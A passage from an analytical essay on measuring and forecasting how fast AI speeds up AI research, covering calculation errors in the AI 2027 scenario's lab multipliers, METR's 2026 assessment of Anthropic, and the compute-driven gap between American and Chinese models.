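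Agreement between several methods doesn't remove the problem of hand-chosen parameters either. The AI Futures Project found it encouraging that its three methods gave similar dates in 2026, but acknowledged that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. The estimates of k raise the same concern for a lead measured in months.

A scenario also includes choices that were never meant as estimates. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to describe the most likely outcome on the most important questions, then had to fill in many details that it considered individually unlikely. A forecaster who changes the scenario's inputs should therefore test a range of values for figures such as the two-month starting lag, rather than treat them as measurements.

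### Common errors in the calculation

Four mistakes are easy to make when comparing projects, and some change the answer more than any reasonable disagreement about the exponent.

- Counting the chip shortage twice. "Half the pace" in *AI 2027* already includes DeepCent's smaller chip stock. Multiplying it by 0.61 to account for the chips again gives a k of 0.30 and a lag of 11.2 months. A multiplier that describes only the quality of an AI system does need a separate adjustment for chips, so a forecaster has to check what each figure includes.

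- Comparing multipliers that have different baselines. With OpenBrain's AI and half its chips, DeepCent would work 20 times as fast as its own human staff but only 15 times as fast as OpenBrain's. Dividing the 20 by OpenBrain's 25 gives a k of 0.8 and a lag of 3 months, while the correct ratio of 0.61 gives 4.6 months. Figures for coding speed need the same care. The 20x that Kokotajlo expects from an automated coder describes how much faster programmers work, so it isn't comparable to the superhuman coder's 5x for all algorithmic progress.

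- Using national totals for a single project. A five-to-one American advantage in chips suggests an s of 0.2 and a lag of 10.7 months, but in *AI 2027* DeepCent competes with one American company and s is 0.5. Even a company's total can be too high. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, but noted that Google didn't use all of it for AI.

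- Holding the gap in AI quality fixed. DeepCent's multiplier is 40% of OpenBrain's in August. If that ratio stayed the same, DeepCent would have a multiplier of 100 in November, when OpenBrain reaches 250 in the race ending. Its two- or three-month lag implies only about 25. The opposite mistake is to include the August quality gap in k before using the lag formula, which already accounts for how the gap changes. Multiplying 0.61 by 0.4 gives a k of 0.24 and a lag of 14.5 months, about three times the base case.

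## Checking the estimates against what has been measured

A company whose multiplier reaches 5 should make total progress three times as fast as normal, because algorithms account for about half of normal progress. If its models kept improving at the old rate, the estimate of 5 would be wrong. Evidence can therefore refute an estimated multiplier, but nobody can observe a multiplier directly, because that would require comparing the company with a version of itself without recent AI.

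A company could come close to measuring how much AI speeds up its research by making some of its teams work without AI for several months, but this would set it back in a race. Researchers instead count the code written and experiments run, ask staff how much AI helps them, or compare a company's current progress with its past progress.

### Code counts and staff surveys

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, doubling research labour makes algorithmic progress only about 1.4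 times faster.

OpenAI's researchers also write code faster and run more experiments than they used to. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says overall progress probably won't speed up as much, because research has many other bottlenecks.

Surveys have different problems. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR found the answers to be weak evidence for this because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

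### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on a leading company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

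The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

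METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, though it thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. On its own, AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, which are much closer to a multiplier than benchmark scores are, so the public has to trust METR's judgement on both the doubling and the 80%.

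The unreleased models in METR's data make a large difference. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and no other change in the trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits the data well, which would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

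Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to these models. But the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, well inside METR's baseline period, so they can explain the later doubling only if their benefits kept growing.

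#### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

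The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed from current ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress.

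### From capability growth to a multiplier

For capability growth to double, algorithmic progress has to more than double, because the rest of progress hasn't sped up. *AI 2027* attributes half of progress to algorithms and half to compute, which implies a multiplier of 3 on algorithmic progress. Cotra estimates the multiplier at 2.5 to 3.

Research labour has to increase by a larger factor than the speed of algorithmic progress, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the research labour. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a labour multiplier of about 12, which would make algorithmic progress about 3.5 times as fast and total progress 2.2 times as fast. The match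 is encouraging, but it relies on the kind of self-report that METR has criticised.

The next table converts several readings of METR's evidence into *AI 2027*'s multiplier. Every row except the fourth attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. All rows then use the rule of equal halves, so the multiplier is twice the AI-driven speed of total progress, minus 1.

| Reading of the evidence | Growth compared with before | Speed due to AI | Implied multiplier | When OpenBrain reaches it |
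|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's low figure | 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x | 1.32x | 1.6 | During 2026 |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper trend | 1.63x | 1.5x | 2.0 | About January 2027 |
| Main estimate, with less credit for AI | 1.9x | 1.4x | 1.8 | Late 2026 |
| Main estimate | 1.9x | 1.7x | 2.4 | About January 2027 |
| METR's high figure | 3x | 2.6x | 4.2 | March 2027 |

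By January 2027 in the scenario, the latest version of Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 2 and Agent-2 gives it 3. METR's evidence from the autumn of 2026 is therefore compatible with real progress being several months behind the scenario or several months ahead, and the main estimate is slightly ahead. The evidence does not test the multipliers of 25 and above.

The fourth row comes from an objection to METR's attribution of 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that does not rule out growth in research compute. Tadepalli's model gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and research compute 0.45. If both grow in step, AI accounts for only 55% of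 the share METR attributes to it, or 44% of the acceleration.

This objection applies directly to *AI 2027*'s definition, which allows only a minimal amount of extra compute. If Tadepalli is right, part of the apparent multiplier comes from a larger experiment budget. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its research compute grew. If extra chips were hard to get, the company would have added fewer than assumed in the model, and AI's share of the speedup would be higher.

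#### Benchmarks and real research

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and research often isn't well specified. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. By extrapolation, the best models in September 2026 can complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the equivalent task length for real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

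Naam concludes that the influential forecasts are wrong. The data are strong evidence against using a benchmark trend to measure how long a research project AI can handle. They are weaker evidence about the multiplier, because a researcher who hands over dozens of short tasks a day can still work much faster. The data come from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic hasn't published anything comparable.

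### How the forecasters graded themselves

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75% in July after more data came in. Compute growth was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding skill, was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%.

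The speed-up from AI was behind the scenario's forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their estimate for the end of that year was about what they had originally assumed for the scenario's starting point.

METR's assessment reversed this conclusion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was making total progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, which they estimate is five months ahead of the scenario. Under the rule of equal halves, the lead is only about two months, so its size depends on how one converts capability growth into research speed.

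Together, the two gradings imply that AI's contribution to research grew in about ten months by as much as the scenario projected for nearly two years. Some of that is probably a real surge, and some is noise in estimates that depend heavily on judgement.

The group's own model did badly on this test. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's parameters, had put the chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November at less than 4%. When Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched METR's figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moves later if the simulations also have to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, because many of those that reach 1.7x by November had been growing faster than that.

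All the forecasters, using several methods, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They name METR's assessment as their single most important reason. Their forecast changed a lot in three months because of this one assessment, which is mostly redacted, so it could change again if the redacted evidence were released.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

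METR's work has no public counterpart at a Chinese laboratory, so forecasters can't check DeepCent's multiplier of 10 even this loosely, but they can compare the models. The table lists the gaps already mentioned. It converts points on Epoch AI's index into months at 15 points a year, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's scores rose before the acceleration, on the assumption that the two indexes have similar scales.

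| Comparison | American lead | In months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, January 2025 (read off a chart by SCSP) | 3 points | About 2 |
| The same, November 2025 | 9 points | About 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, 2026 | 5 points | About 4 |
| Index cited by the AI Futures Project, mid-2026 | Given in months | About 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and a closed American model | Given in days | About 3 |

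The last row understates the lag behind the frontier, because the best closed models still score well above Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Leads are also hard to express in months while progress is speeding up, because the same gap in scores takes less time to cover. The conversion should use the follower's pace, since the follower has to cover the gap, but nobody has measured that pace as carefully as METR measured Anthropic's. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's scores now rise by 29 points a year, and at that rate a 5-point lead equals two months instead of four.

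All five comparisons use released models. If Anthropic's best internal model were three months ahead of its best public one, a measured lead of 5 points would really be about 12.

### Has the gap followed the chips?

If compute determines research speed, the American lead should grow when China's compute falls relative to OpenAI's. That has probably happened since 2024, because China's share of world compute has shrunk while OpenAI's has grown. The lead widened during 2025 but narrowed again in 2026. It had also shrunk sharply between September 2023 and January 2025, when export controls were already in force.

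The size of the change is a harder test. In Parrack's comparison of a leading American laboratory with its Chinese counterpart, the Chinese laboratory has about 0.29 times as much compute. With equally good human researchers, little help from AI and a compute exponent of 0.40, it would work at 61% of the American laboratory's speed. It would then have fallen another seven months behind between January 2025 and July 2026, but by the rough conversion above it fell only about two months further behind.

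Leaks can account for the difference. If about 9% of the gap leaks away each month, a lag of 2.4 months grows to 4 over that period, which is consistent with the index. But an exponent of 0.20 with leaks of 4% a month gives the same result. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the gap alone whether chips matter a lot and copying offsets the shortage, or whether chips matter much less.

Other factors also make the measured gap a less reliable guide to relative research speed. Published research and distillation narrow the gap without speeding up the follower's own research. When the leader delays a release, the gap narrows even if the follower makes no progress.

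American laboratories can also be compared with one another, and they differ less in the chips they can buy. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had about 70% of OpenAI's compute. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's combined exponent of 0.72, its research would be about 77% as fast as OpenAI's. Yet the AI Futures Project estimated that the top American companies, including Anthropic, were only zero to two months apart in early 2026. Meta's AI laboratory had more than 80% of Anthropic's chips, but its Llama 4 models of 2025 were well behind Anthropic's.

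These cases are consistent with the compute theory, which predicts only modest differences between laboratories with similar chip stocks. But they show that hiring, research decisions and the choice of what to build can outweigh a 20% or 30% difference in chips. Having half as many chips is a larger handicap, but not large enough for a forecaster to ignore everything else.

### What a better test would need

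A direct test of k needs speed-up figures and compute data from at least two laboratories, measured against the same baseline. At present each company assesses its own progress. Anthropic has its version of Epoch's index, and OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) introduces one for OpenAI's models. The 1.4x for all developers and the 1.9x for Anthropic each compare progress with its own earlier rate, so dividing the first by the second does not give a relative speed. A slow laboratory that doubled its pace would score as high as a fast one that did the same.

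The laboratories would also have to measure algorithmic progress in training runs of the same size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in small training runs and by 4 in runs 100,000 times larger. A trailing laboratory that trained only small models would measure a 10% gain from a technique that quadrupled the leader's efficiency. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data that would show how much this matters.

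Checking the estimates would require data that separates the compute used for experiments, running copies of AI researchers, training and serving customers. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through the assessment.

Even then, two measurements as uncertain as METR's could not settle the question for a follower with half the leader's chips. The confidence interval for Anthropic's acceleration spans almost a factor of two. If a second laboratory's figure were independent and equally uncertain, a measured k of 0.61 would be consistent with true values from about 0.39 to 0.95, a range that covers almost every estimate derived for DeepCent.

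Comparing laboratories with very different chip stocks would reveal more. For a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute, k would be 0.40 if the exponent is 0.40 and 0.10 if it is 1, a difference that even rough measurements could detect. Alternatively, one company could randomly assign compute budgets to its teams, in the kind of experiment Ho and Whitfill proposed. If some teams also had to work without recent AI, the experiment would come closer to measuring the multiplier.
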